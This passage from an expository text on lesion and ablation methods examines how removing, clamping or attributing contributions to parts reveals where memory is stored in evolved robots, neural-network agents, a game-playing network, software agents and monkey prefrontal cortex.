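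This is a fair description of the program, since the signal that made the prey run had dropped to almost nothing, but the experiment is weak. Gershenson and colleagues describe single runs and give no success rates. The prey without memory had also never learned to avoid the spot, and the trained prey turned back so early that no intact prey ever faced the chase. Two hungry predators might have caught an intact prey as well.

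A better test would put intact and lesioned prey, all untrained, into the same chase many times. It would also need a condition without a delay, which the experimenter could create by giving the prey all-round vision. Switching off each of the two memories separately would show which one keeps the prey running.

### Removing a memory and building without one

Gershenson and colleagues switched off the two short-term memories before the prey had learned about the spot. If they had done so afterwards, the prey would probably still have turned back, because the program stores the learned association in its connection strengths, not in those memories. A part can therefore be needed to learn a behaviour but not to carry it out.

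Removing a part from a finished system tests what the part does there, while building a system without the part tests how well such a system can manage. In the prey, building without short-term memory would impair avoidance of the spot more than removing the memory later. In other systems, removal does more harm. Suppose a robot scores 95% with a memory unit and 50% once an engineer removes it, while a robot that develops without the unit scores 75%. The finished robot would then depend heavily on the unit, but another robot could find a different way to do most of the job.

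Removal can also exaggerate a part's importance, because the remaining parts may receive inputs that never occurred in training. SimpleARM largely avoids this problem because Zhang and colleagues added it to already trained networks, which had never adapted to it.

In *Detour behavior in evolving robots*, Miglino, Denaro and colleagues (1998) compared robots that had evolved with and without memory units. The robots were simulated Kheperas, the small wheeled robots also used in the road sign problem, and had to go around an obstacle to reach a target they could lose sight of on the way. The robots with memory units did better, but Miglino and colleagues argue that the units need not have stored the target's position.

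Their argument depends on what a network can do when the robot's sensors detect nothing. Without memory units, a network always gives the same output for the same input, so a robot in open space might drive straight ahead indefinitely. Memory units supply a changing signal that the network generates itself, so the robot could drive forward for two seconds and then turn, even though its sensors had detected nothing new. The units could work as a timer, and their activity could be the same wherever the target was.

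The difference in performance fits both explanations, since a robot with a stored position should also beat a robot with no memory. A third group of robots, given a changing clock signal that their sensors couldn't influence, would help to separate the explanations. If these robots did as well as the robots with memory units, a stored position would not be needed to explain the advantage. Recording the memory units while the target was out of view in different places would test more directly what information they carry.

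In a more recent comparison, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained simulated foragers with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. Each forager lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares but perceives only a window of 9 by 11. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The standard forager has a recurrent network, in which the state at one moment feeds into the state at the next.

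Foragers without recurrence often got trapped in small loops and survived for much less time. This makes sense because a forager without memory that returns to the same view in the same bodily condition cannot take into account that it was just there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the comparison an ablation, but they trained these foragers without recurrence rather than removing it from trained ones, so the result mainly shows how much recurrence helps a forager learn the task.

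Network size might also explain part of the gap. Shrinking the recurrent network from 512 units to 64 also made the foragers perform worse, and a network without recurrent connections has fewer connections for the same number of units. A fair comparison would match the two networks in size.

It is also unclear what a forager needs its recurrence to store. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could estimate a forager's position up to 50–100 steps in the past or future from the state of its recurrent network, but they had also trained the network to predict that position. When they left out this training, the estimates fell to chance. Those foragers still had recurrence but did worse in large arenas, which suggests that a record of position is useful there. We can't tell from the poor performance of foragers without recurrence how much of the benefit of recurrence comes from that record and how much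 comes from other information the network might retain.

### A cue stored as a place in the corridor

*Making the Environment an Informative Place* (Pezzulo and Nolfi, 2019) describes two ways of acting correctly when different situations can produce the same sensor readings. A robot can combine the readings with information from an internal state, or it can act early on so that its later readings differ. Hunter's rats did the second when they kept their bodies pointed at the lit box. Evolved robots often do it too, since evolution selects whatever works, with or without internal memory.

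Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, studied this with a simulated round robot, 17 centimetres across, in a double T-maze. The robot drives up a corridor past two green beacons, each on the left or the right. The beacons indicate which way to turn, the first for the first junction and the second for the second. With four possible destinations, a robot that picked one at random would be right a quarter of the time. The corridor lengths and the robot's starting position and heading vary from trial to trial.

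Carvalho and Nolfi evolved robots with three kinds of network. In the simplest, the sensors connect directly to the motors, so the robot has no internal memory. The second kind adds six internal neurons whose state depends partly on their own previous state. The third also connects these neurons to one another. Carvalho and Nolfi evolved ten populations with each kind of network and tested the best robots over 600 trials.

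| Network | Success of the best robot | How often it still reached the correct destination after being moved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors connected directly to motors | 71.7% | Almost never |
| Six internal neurons added | 92.8% | Almost never |
| Internal neurons also connected to one another | 96.3% | 60% |

A score of 71.7% is high for a robot with no internal memory. The robot achieves this by changing its position in the corridor as it passes the beacons. After two beacons on the right, it drives close to the right wall. It turns right at the first junction because the right wall is nearer, and it comes out on the right side of the next corridor, so it turns right again. After a right beacon and then a left one, it moves to the middle. From there it still turns right at the first junction, but it comes out on the left side of the next corridor and then turns left.

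Carvalho and Nolfi trained a small separate network to predict the robot's destination from its sideways position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction. The predictions were 84% accurate. This shows that the robot's position and heading correlate with its destination, but a hidden internal state could in principle have produced this correlation.

Once in each trial, during the delay, the experimenters moved a robot to a position and heading that would normally lead to a different destination. The best robot with direct connections and the best robot with separate internal neurons went to the destination that matched their new position in 98% of cases. These robots therefore use external memory, with their position and heading carrying the cue. This evidence is stronger than a removal would give, because the experimenters replaced one stored value with another and the behaviour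 followed the new value.

The robot with separate internal neurons scored 21 points higher than the robot without them, but the neurons don't seem to have stored the beacons. After the move, the robot's destination depended on its position, just as it did for the robot with no internal neurons. The neurons seem to have helped in other ways. They brought the robot to the beacons along a more consistent path, with about a third of the variance in sideways position, and they partly filtered out noise from its sensors and motors. Removing them from the finished robot might well lower its score in the maze, but that loss wouldn't show that they had stored the cue.

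The robot with interconnected neurons also had some internal memory. After the move, it returned to its original route and reached the correct destination in 60% of cases. When Carvalho and Nolfi held it in its new position for one second, the success rate fell to 20%, and after three seconds it never recovered. So its internal record of the cue was short-lived, while its position in the corridor would last until someone moved it.

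This robot's position and internal state can each carry the cue, so resetting its internal neurons during an undisturbed trial might change nothing. An experimenter would have to reset the neurons in some trials, move the robot in others, and do both in the rest. Carvalho and Nolfi only moved the robot. If its recovery after a move depends on the internal neurons, resetting them just after the move should eliminate the 60% recovery.

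The best robots of the three kinds differed, but success rates across all ten populations of each kind did not differ significantly. Only a minority of populations came close to solving the maze. Evolution often failed to produce the better robots that an internal memory made possible.

Carvalho and Nolfi also tried to prevent external memory from developing. In one set of experiments, they narrowed the corridors to 29 centimetres, which left the robots little room to choose a side. In another, they randomly nudged the robots sideways and turned them slightly, about three times a second. Robots that evolved under either condition performed much worse, including those that could have developed an internal memory. In the narrow maze, most learned to reach only one of the four destinations. Because the robots evolved under these conditions, the experiments again tested building robots without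 a memory rather than removing one. A removal test would have put a robot that had already evolved in the wider maze into a narrow one.

Robots that were nudged in only half of their trials did better. The best one could recover from being moved in most cases, even after a three-second wait, so its internal memory was much more durable. Its population evolved the ability to solve the undisturbed maze before the ability to recover from a move. Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that learning to store the cue in the corridor helps internal memory evolve.

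That may be right, but one of their comparisons counts against it. Another group evolved without nudges for the first 2,000 generations and with them for the next 2,000. These robots had plenty of time to develop external memory first but did not do significantly better than robots nudged throughout. The half-nudged group's success may come more from the easier mixture of trials than from the order in which the two kinds of memory appear.

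### A cue stored as motion

A robot can also retain a cue without a part dedicated to storage. In *Maze Navigation and Memory with Physical Reservoir Computers*, Johnson, Philippides and Husbands controlled a simulated e-puck, another small wheeled robot, with four networks of masses joined by springs and dampers. One network had only nine masses, two of them fixed in place. The robot's sensors push on some of the masses, the motion spreads through the springs, and a weighted sum of that motion drives the wheels.

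The robot explores a T-maze until it finds a target zone at the end of the left or right arm. The experimenters then put it back at the start, and it has to go straight to the same arm. Johnson and colleagues evolved the stiffness of the springs, the strength of the dampers and the output weights until they had successful controllers, but they report no success rates.

The motion of such a network always dies away unless something renews it. If it halved every ten seconds, about 4% would be left after 45 seconds. Johnson and colleagues therefore gave one network a feedback loop that could have sustained a signal longer. The robots that succeeded with this loop showed no sign of a lasting memory, and controllers evolved without it also succeeded. With or without the loop, motion from the earlier visit appears to have survived for about 45 seconds, long enough to affect the turn at the junction.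 Earlier robots with neural networks had solved a similar task by storing the target's location in the state of a single node.

This motion is inside the controller, so it isn't external memory in the way a place in the corridor would be. But the springs that retain the cue also steer the robot, so cutting one could impair steering even when the robot has nothing to remember. The experimenter would then find general damage instead of a selective deficit. A removal test could therefore miss a real carrier that isn't a separate part.

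A better test would change the weights' motion but leave the springs in place. An experimenter could bring all the weights to rest just before the junction. If their motion carries the cue, the robot should then choose an arm at random, but its steering should soon recover as its sensors push the weights again. As a control, the experimenter could stop the weights at the same point in a maze with only one arm open, where the robot needs no memory to turn correctly. In a simulation, the experimenter could also easily copy the position and speed of every weight from a run with the target on the left into a run with the target on the right, and see which way the robot turns.

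The experimenter should also move the robot sideways in the corridor. Returning it to the start removes any cue in its position, but the remaining motion could soon push it towards one wall, and its position could then carry the cue the rest of the way. The springs would need to retain the cue for only a few seconds rather than 45 seconds. Johnson and colleagues don't report stopping the weights or moving the robot, so the idea that the motion lasts until the junction is plausible but untested.

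## Finding the memory inside a simulated network

SimpleARM's designers could remove its memory because they had built it as a separate layer. In an evolved network, no one has assigned functions to the parts, so the experimenter has to find out which units, if any, carry a cue. Simulation makes this search easier because the experimenter can disable any unit, repeat the test thousands of times and check the result against the wiring.

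### A forager's command neuron

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) searched for memory in simulated foragers. Each forager lives for 150 steps in a walled arena that has poison throughout but food only in a zone in the south-west corner. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a version in which the arena is a grid of 30 by 30 squares, with a food zone of 10 by 11 squares, 30 items of food and 250 of poison. A forager's score is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items it eats, divided by the number of food items available, so a perfect forager would score 1.

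At each step, the forager can move forward, turn or try to eat. It senses only its own square and three squares ahead. It can detect an item in these squares, but it can smell whether the item is food or poison only when standing on it. A network of 15 to 50 neurons controls the forager, and each neuron is either firing or silent. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues evolved the strengths of the connections over 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

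The successful foragers had two ways of moving, exploring and grazing. When exploring, a forager travels in straight lines and ignores items to either side, which helps it find the food zone. When grazing, it turns to examine those items and stays in a small area, which helps it eat the food once it is there. A forager that can't sense its position scores close to zero if it only explores or only grazes.

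In each successful network, a single neuron controlled the switch between exploring and grazing. The forager explored while this neuron fired and grazed while it was silent. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues called it a command neuron, biologists' term for a single neuron that turns a whole pattern of behaviour on or off in animals such as crayfish and sea slugs.

Some foragers had an extra sensor that gave their coordinates in the arena. Their command neuron was silent in and around the south-west corner and fired elsewhere. This firing pattern needs no memory, because the sensor gives the forager's position at every step.

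Other foragers evolved without the position sensor. Their command neuron was also mostly silent in the food zone, so a map of its activity looked much the same. But the neuron fell silent after each meal and started firing again some steps later. The cue was the meal, which was gone by the time it affected the forager's movements. A forager kept grazing as long as it kept finding food, and went exploring after it had found nothing for a while.

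A strong connection from the neuron to itself keeps it firing once it has started. Eating sends it a strong inhibitory signal, which stops it. The rest of its input fluctuates from step to step, and the neuron starts again when that input reaches about one standard deviation above its average. The connection to itself then keeps it firing. The silence lasted 4.74 steps on average.

The fluctuations come partly from the items the forager meets, so the length of the memory depends on the arena as well as the network. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues removed all the poison, the forager's score fell by 10%, although the task should have become easier. The neuron had evolved among 250 items of poison, and without them its activity was no longer a good measure of the time since the last meal.

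### What clamping the neuron showed

Clamping a neuron means holding its activity at a fixed value. When Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped the command neuron on, the forager explored wherever it was, even among food. When they clamped it off, the forager grazed everywhere. They got the same result whether or not the forager had a position sensor, so they couldn't tell from clamping alone which command neurons carried a memory, but they could tell by moving the food.

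| | Forager with a position sensor | Forager without one |
|---|---|---|
| Command neuron is silent | Near the south-west corner | For a few steps after eating |
| Neuron clamped on | Explores everywhere | Explores everywhere |
| Neuron clamped off | Grazes everywhere | Grazes everywhere |
| Food zone moved | Still grazes in the old corner and scores near zero | Grazes in the new zone |
| Food in two zones | Grazes only in the south-west corner | Grazes in both |

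Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then took one forager without a position sensor and clamped each of its interneurons, the neurons between the inputs and outputs, at its own average activity. The score fell significantly only when they clamped the command neuron.

Clamping a part at its average is often a better way to find a memory than removing the part. If a neuron always fires, and other neurons need that constant input, silencing it could stop the network from working, but holding it at its average changes nothing. The same is true of a memory circuit's power supply, as long as its output is constant. Clamping at the average therefore identifies parts whose variation matters. These include sensors as well as memory stores, since both have to vary with the cue.

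The forager could still tell food from poison whatever Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did to the interneurons, so clamping hadn't damaged the smell sensor or the ability to eat. But this result is a weak control for difficulty, because telling food from poison depends on direct connections from the inputs to the outputs. Those connections bypass the interneurons, so even a crude disruption of the interneurons would have spared this ability.

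A replacement experiment gives better evidence. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues overrode the command neuron with a random process and let the rest of the network run as usual. The process switched the neuron off after every meal. At each later step, it switched the neuron back on with one probability if the forager sensed a wall and another if it didn't. With the best pair of probabilities, the forager scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved forager. So a signal that depends only on recent meals, walls and chance can replace the neuron with little loss in performance. This makes it hard to argue that the neuron was merely supporting a memory held somewhere else.

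Clamping one neuron at a time worked well here because a single neuron controlled the switch. In a 1999 draft of the paper, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues mention other foragers whose food zone was in the middle of the arena. These also seemed to switch between ways of moving, but no single neuron was responsible.

The draft and the published paper also differ on what the first forager's other interneurons do. According to the draft, their combined activity drives the fluctuations that start the command neuron firing again, whereas the published paper says they only provide constant inputs. Clamping them one at a time can't show which account is right, because the rest would still fluctuate. The published paper reports that clamping "all the other interneurons" did no significant harm, which would settle the question if Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped them together, but the results they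 plot are for one neuron at a time.

### Two stores that can each do the job

Two memory stores are redundant if they can back each other up, as a pair of kidneys do. Suppose a robot has two stores, A and B, and each can record by itself which side the lamp was on. The robot's scores on delay trials, invented for this example, are as follows.

| Stores intact | Correct turns |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
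| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Both | 90% |

Removing either store alone from the intact robot has no effect, but removing both leaves it guessing. Running more trials of the single removals wouldn't reveal an effect, because there is none. Each store already holds the cue when the experimenter removes the other, so the robot doesn't have to learn to compensate.

The obvious remedy is to remove A and B together, but the experimenter must first know which parts to pair. A network with 50 units has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. The experimenter also needs a way to draw a conclusion about each unit from all those results.

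### Predicting the effect of several lesions

One approach assigns a number to each part's contribution and uses these numbers to predict what happens when several parts are missing. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) introduced an algorithm that learns from a small set of lesions and predicts the results of others. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) developed this into functional contribution analysis, which chooses the contributions that make those predictions as accurate as possible.

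In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Lesion the network in many different combinations and record the score each time.
2. Give every part a provisional contribution.
3. For each combination, add up the contributions of the parts that are still intact.
4. Fit a rising curve that converts this total into a predicted score.
5. Adjust the contributions and the curve until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded scores.
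6. Check the predictions on combinations that played no part in the fitting.

For the robot with two stores, a contribution of 0.5 for each store fits the results exactly. The total is 0 with neither store, 0.5 with one and 1 with both, and the curve converts these totals into 50%, 90% and 90%. Removing one store has no effect because the curve is flat from 0.5 to 1. An experimenter who removed only one store at a time would give each a contribution of zero and wrongly predict 90% after removing both.

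Aharonov-Barki and colleagues applied functional contribution analysis to the networks of evolved agents. It predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did, and the contributions it assigned were stable. They also applied it to individual connections and identified those that contributed most.

A single total can't describe every network. Suppose each store also needs its own power supply, so that the robot remembers the lamp if it has store A with supply A, or store B with supply B. The mismatched pairs, store A with supply B and store B with supply A, don't work. Since the curve rises, each working pair must have a higher total than either mismatched pair. But the two working pairs contain the same four parts as the two mismatched pairs, so the working totals must add up to the same number as the mismatched totals. No set of contributions can satisfy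 both requirements. The experimenter could fix this by giving some pairs contributions of their own, but would then have to decide which pairs.

### Shapley values

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan et al., 2004) uses a different method, multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. It is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. The analysis divides the network's score among its parts in the same way.

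To calculate each part's Shapley value, the experimenter lesions all the parts, then restores them one by one in some order, noting how much the score changes each time. The experimenter repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each part. With two stores, there are only two orders.

| Order of restoring | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 40 |
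| Average | 20 | 20 |

Each store has a Shapley value of 20 points, although removing either one from the intact robot does not lower its score. Shapley values always add up to the whole difference in score, which here is the 40 points between guessing and remembering. Interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that doesn't change the score in any combination gets zero. In the robot with two stores and two supplies, each of the four parts gets 10 points.

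Those four equal values show that this method doesn't separate storage from support either, since the supplies get as much credit as the stores.

A Shapley value also doesn't show how parts work together. Suppose a different robot has just one store and one supply and needs both. Restoring either part alone adds nothing, and then restoring the other adds 40 points, so each part again has a value of 20. These are the same values as for the two redundant stores, although removing one part from this robot would lower its score by 40 points instead of leaving it unchanged.

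An extension of the method distinguishes the two cases. The experimenter finds the value of the two parts treated as one, then subtracts the value each has when the other is missing. A negative result means that the parts overlap, as with the redundant stores (40 − 40 − 40 = −40), and a positive result means that they contribute more together than separately, as with the store and its only supply (40 − 0 − 0 = 40).

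To look for a memory, the experimenter can divide the selective loss among the network's parts by calculating each part's value on delay trials and subtracting its value on trials without a delay. Shapley values suit this because the difference between a part's two values is exactly its value for the difference between the two scores. Calculating a separate value for each output is also useful in much larger systems. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to networks that generate text, images and speech, where a unit can contribute differently to each of thousands of outputs.

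The method can require a lot of computation because each extra part doubles the number of combinations. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, 19 have 524,288, and 100 have more than 10^30, too many for any computer to test. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orders. In the robot with two stores, each order gives a store either 0 or 40 points, so the standard error after 100 random orders is 2 points, plus any error from the limited number of trials. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) uses more efficient variants to extend the analysis to foraging networks of up to 100 elements.

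Sampling combinations is much less practical in animals. An experimenter can restore a simulated neuron and immediately remove another, but testing a new combination with permanent surgery requires another animal. Keinan and colleagues also analysed data from reversible deactivation, which allows an experimenter to test several combinations in one animal.

### Lesioning every part of a game-playing network

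Researchers have also compared single and multiple lesions in a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves along the bottom of the screen, shooting at descending aliens and dodging their shots. The evolved network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. It learned the game but played it badly, scoring 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a person.

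The researchers first lesioned every neuron and every connection separately, 70 lesions in all, and ran 8,192 games for each. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. For this they tested about 70,000 combinations of lesions, a small sample of those possible, with 16 games each.

The two methods agreed that most parts mattered little. They disagreed most about a neuron whose output means "do nothing".

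| Part | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| The do-nothing neuron | Almost none | Highest of any neuron |
| Its connection to itself | Largest loss from any connection | Highest of any connection |
| One input connection to it | Little | Strongly negative |

The results of the single lesions look contradictory. Cutting the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, which also removed that connection and ten others, did almost no damage.

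The wiring explains this. The input connection excites the do-nothing neuron, and the neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. In the intact network, the neuron never controls the player, which keeps moving and firing. When the researchers cut the inhibitory connection, the neuron's activity built up, and after about 150 steps the player began to stand still. When they cut the input connection as well, nothing excited the neuron and the score recovered. In animals, too, a second lesion can undo the effect of the first. Researchers first found this in cats and call it the Sprague effect.

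The inhibitory connection cancels an unhelpful input and holds no record of anything the player needs later. The player would do just as well if both the connection and the input were removed. But cutting the connection alone makes the score collapse, so it is easy to mistake for a memory. Someone might make this mistake after learning that, in the forager, a connection from the command neuron to itself kept the record of whether the forager had recently eaten, and then looking for similar connections in the game-playing network. The researchers scored whole games and ran no separate trials that needed a memory, so neither kind of lesion could have shown which parts carried a cue.

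Multiple lesions revealed the important pair of connections, but the value of the whole neuron is harder to interpret. Removing the neuron removes both the harmful input and the connection that cancels it, so it isn't obvious why the neuron should have the highest value. Part of the reason may be that Shapley values give equal weight to every stage of rebuilding the network. With 19 neurons, nearly half of the measurements for any one neuron come from networks missing more than half of the others. A neuron could therefore get a high value for what it does in a badly damaged network, even if it does very little in an intact one.

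Studies of delayed control usually aim to explain how the intact animal or robot behaves, so it may be better to give more weight to combinations with only a few lesions. These combinations would still reveal the two redundant stores and the pair of connections in the game-playing network, but they would miss a memory with many backups.

The researchers also kept the network fixed, so it couldn't compensate by learning, as a mouse might after an experimenter silences part of its brain. That makes the results easier to interpret, but they may underestimate how misleading lesions can be in animals.

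### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried lesions on a simulation of an early microprocessor, a chip that engineers already understood completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and found that some removals stopped one video game from running but not the others.

A neuroscientist who found a brain area like this might well conclude that it was specialised for that game. Jonas and Kording called such a conclusion "grossly misleading". A transistor does a simple electrical job whatever program is running, and one game may depend on that job at a moment when another doesn't. If the first game required the player to remember something and the second didn't, removing the transistor would cause the same selective deficit expected from removing a memory store. To see the mistake, an experimenter would need a third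 game that was as similar as possible to the first but didn't require memory.

One reply is that brains differ from chips in ways that matter here. A chip has huge numbers of nearly identical transistors and runs very different tasks through the same few circuits. Brains have many types of neuron, some of which respond to specific things, and an animal can usually lose a single neuron without visible effect. A chip also tends either to run a program or to crash, while an animal's performance can decline gradually. A transistor may therefore be the wrong part to compare with a brain area. Removing a whole block of the chip, such as a register that holds a number between two steps of a calculation, would be a fairer comparison and might be more informative.

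This reply is partly right. We don't know how similar the microprocessor is to a brain in the relevant ways, so it doesn't show that brain lesions are usually misleading. But it does show that a clean, repeatable selective deficit isn't enough to prove specialisation, since the same pattern appeared in a machine known not to be specialised in that way. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to the game-playing network, because its score can fall gradually and its connections evolved rather than being designed by an engineer. Single lesions still gave a misleading picture of it.

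### Removing several functions at once

So far, each lesion has removed a part that the experimenter could identify. In larger programs, though, one piece of code often does several jobs, and removing it stops them all. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, had this problem with software agents they had built themselves. The five agents have continuing duties in a simulated mining settlement, such as drawing water and hauling ore. Each agent stores beliefs, which are recorded statements it can use to choose its actions.

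A gate controls which observations become lasting beliefs. Marsden and colleagues ran the settlement for seven simulated days, three times with the gate and three times with it removed.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stored beliefs | 817 | 44,021 |
| Average number of successful actions | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| Beliefs about the agents' own current work | 12 to 18 per run | None |

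The number of successful actions ranged from 16 to 18 with the gate and from 5 to 7 without it. Without the gate, the agents also stopped forming any beliefs about work they had just done. The gate stores nothing, and removing it left the agents with 54 times as many records as before. But an observer who saw only the loss of beliefs could easily mistake the gate for the place where agents store a record of their work.

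Marsden and colleagues couldn't establish which of the gate's functions mattered. The gate filters out observations that aren't new, limits how many an agent takes in, and provides their route into the store. The ablation removed all three functions. Any one of them might account for most of the damage, or the agents might cope with losing any one but not all three. Marsden and colleagues were therefore right to attribute the damage only to the gate as a whole, and researchers who report ablations should do this more often. The problem differs from a fat-handed intervention on a whole and its parts, because these three functions could in principle be switched off separately.

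Three functions give only eight combinations, so the designers could test them all. At three runs each, that would take 24 runs, fewer than the 48 in Marsden and colleagues' next experiment. The designers could then calculate a Shapley value for each function and use the interactions between functions to see whether one can make up for another. The hard part would be rewriting the code so that removing one function leaves the other two working normally.

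The results would still apply only to the conditions of the test. Marsden and colleagues also removed the agents' sleep, a period in which the program reorganises its beliefs, and this made no difference in an ordinary week. In a later experiment, they gave the agents material to speculate about. In every run with sleep, but in none without it, an agent formed a false belief about a load of ore and made more than 800 futile attempts to move it.

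## Permanent brain lesions in animals

An experimenter who removes part of an animal's brain can't put it back, and has no complete wiring diagram to check the result against. The best-known attempt to find a memory this way involves the monkey prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes in front of the areas that control movement. Researchers have agreed since the 1930s that damage there makes monkeys fail delayed response tasks, but they still disagree about why.

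### Jacobsen's monkeys

In 1936, Carlyle Jacobsen published the experiments that started the argument. He used a two-choice version of Hunter's task, in which a monkey saw food go into one of two wells and then had to choose between the covered wells. Tsujimoto and Postle (2012), in *The Prefrontal Cortex and Oculomotor Delayed Response*, report that after he removed large parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, the monkeys had little difficulty when they could reach for the food at once. Their scores fell to chance when an opaque screen came down for even a few seconds before the choice.

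Monkeys that took the food at once could evidently see and reach the wells, and still wanted the food. Jacobsen also tested monkeys with lesions in the premotor cortex, just behind the prefrontal cortex, and in the temporal lobes. Only monkeys with prefrontal lesions showed a selective deficit after a delay. He tentatively concluded that they had lost "immediate memory".

The trials without a delay were easier in other ways, however. A monkey that reaches at once can keep its eyes on the baited well. The screen adds a delay, but it also blocks the view, gives the monkey time to look at other things, and makes it choose afresh when the screen rises. Damage to any ability needed to meet these extra demands could produce the same scores.

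By the early 1970s, researchers had traced the deficit to the principal sulcus, a groove along the side of the prefrontal cortex. Removing the cortex in and around this groove impaired performance on delayed-response tasks as much as removing the whole region. Lesions in the parietal cortex, the premotor cortex and several other parts of the frontal lobes usually caused no lasting deficit.

In *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making*, Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2008) removed both banks of the principal sulcus in rhesus monkeys. The monkeys could still learn new problems set in visual scenes, use strategies they had learned before surgery, and adjust their choices when the value of a reward changed. These results make it hard to explain their trouble with delays as a general impairment of learning or motivation.

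*Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, a published lecture (Teuber, 1972), describes a double dissociation that supports the same conclusion. Monkeys with damage around the arcuate sulcus, a groove behind the principal sulcus, did badly when they had to go left or right according to a sound, even if the sound was still playing as they chose. Monkeys with damage to the principal sulcus could do a task of this kind but failed tasks in which they had to remember a location over a delay. So the delay tasks are not just harder versions of the sound task.

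Teuber thought that researchers had made progress on where the deficit comes from but had largely failed to work out what it means. He asked whether the monkeys lacked a memory for places in relation to their own bodies or a memory for which trial had come last, and said the answer might be both or neither.

### Distraction, inhibition and encoding

In 1942, Robert Malmo had already cast doubt on the idea that the lesions caused memory loss. He followed Jacobsen's procedure closely but varied whether the room was light or dark during the delay. The lesioned monkeys scored at chance with the lights on, as Jacobsen's had, but with the lights off they did nearly as well as before surgery. Malmo concluded that they could still remember, but that interference during the delay easily disrupted the memory.

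This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the missing cortex was the monkeys' only store, because changing the lighting could not have restored information that was gone. However, darkness might also have made the monkeys sit still and keep the cue in their posture, as Hunter's rats did. Filming the monkeys in the dark could test this. Either way, a chance score in the light doesn't show that every trace of the cue has gone.

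Lesioned monkeys may instead retain the cue but be unable to hold back a response that was right earlier. The psychologist Jean Piaget devised a task for infants that shows this kind of error. An experimenter hides a toy in one place, A, and lets the infant find it, then hides it in a second place, B, while the infant watches. After a short delay, young infants often reach for A. Diamond and Goldman-Rakic, in *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*, tested infants repeatedly as they grew, along with intact monkeys and monkeys with prefrontal or parietal lesions. They linked success on the task to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part that contains the principal sulcus.

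At 7.5 to 9 months, a delay of 2 to 5 seconds was enough to make infants reach for A, the old hiding place, and older infants needed a longer delay. Failed inhibition explains why the wrong reaches go to A, and fading memory explains why the delay matters, but neither explains both. Both probably contribute, with infants repeating the old reach once their memory of the new hiding place has weakened.

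In Jacobsen's two-well task, an experimenter can't distinguish these explanations from the overall percentage of correct choices. If the food goes left or right at random, a monkey that always returns to the well that held the food on the previous trial will be right about half the time, and so will a monkey that guesses. But the first monkey will be right whenever the food stays on the same side and wrong whenever it switches, while the second will be right about half the time in either case.

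A third alternative to the memory-loss explanation is that the lesion impairs encoding, the process of taking in the cue before the delay begins. D. R. Meyer argued for this at the symposium where Teuber spoke. He discussed object problems in which a monkey learns on one trial which object goes with food and uses this on the next. Monkeys with frontal lesions can do this, but Meyer pointed out that they still do very badly on the classic delayed response task when the experimenter adds the same objects as extra cues. Since the monkeys can retain information about the objects in one task but fail in the other, he traced the problem to what happens before the delay. One obvious difference is that in the classic task the monkey only watches someone else place the food.

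The encoding account also explains why lesioned monkeys succeed when they can reach at once, because a monkey that acts immediately has little need to store anything. The four accounts differ on what should help the monkeys and which location the monkeys should choose when they make an error.

| Account | What the lesion damages | What should help | Where wrong choices should go |
|---|---|---|---|
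| Memory loss | The store itself | A shorter delay | No particular place |
| Distraction | Protection of the stored cue | A dark or quiet delay | No particular place, or towards the distraction |
| Failed inhibition | Control over earlier responses | A longer gap between trials | The place that was right last time |
| Poor encoding | Intake of the cue | A longer or more striking cue | No particular place |

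Malmo's result is evidence against poor encoding as well as against the loss of the only memory store. He darkened the room after the monkeys had seen the food being hidden, which would have been too late to help if they had failed to take in the cue. The result would also fit a cue that was both weakly encoded and easily disrupted, but that explanation combines two accounts.

### Memory loss in half of the visual field

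Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic (1993), in *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions and oculomotor delayed-response performance*, used a much better test of the lesion, in which monkeys responded with their eyes instead of their hands. A monkey looked at a spot in the centre of a screen while a cue appeared briefly to one side, and kept looking at the spot for a delay of 1.5 to 8 seconds. Then it had to move its eyes to where the cue had been. In control trials, the cue was still visible when the monkey moved its eyes.

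The equipment held the monkey's head still, and the task required a steady gaze. Funahashi (2015), in *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited*, stressed that this prevents an animal from using its posture to remember the cue. The precaution matters because some lesions disrupt the use of posture. In experiments Teuber described, dogs had to use their present and past postures to decide which way to turn. Certain lesions on the side of the prefrontal cortex impaired this ability, but lesions nearer the midline did not.

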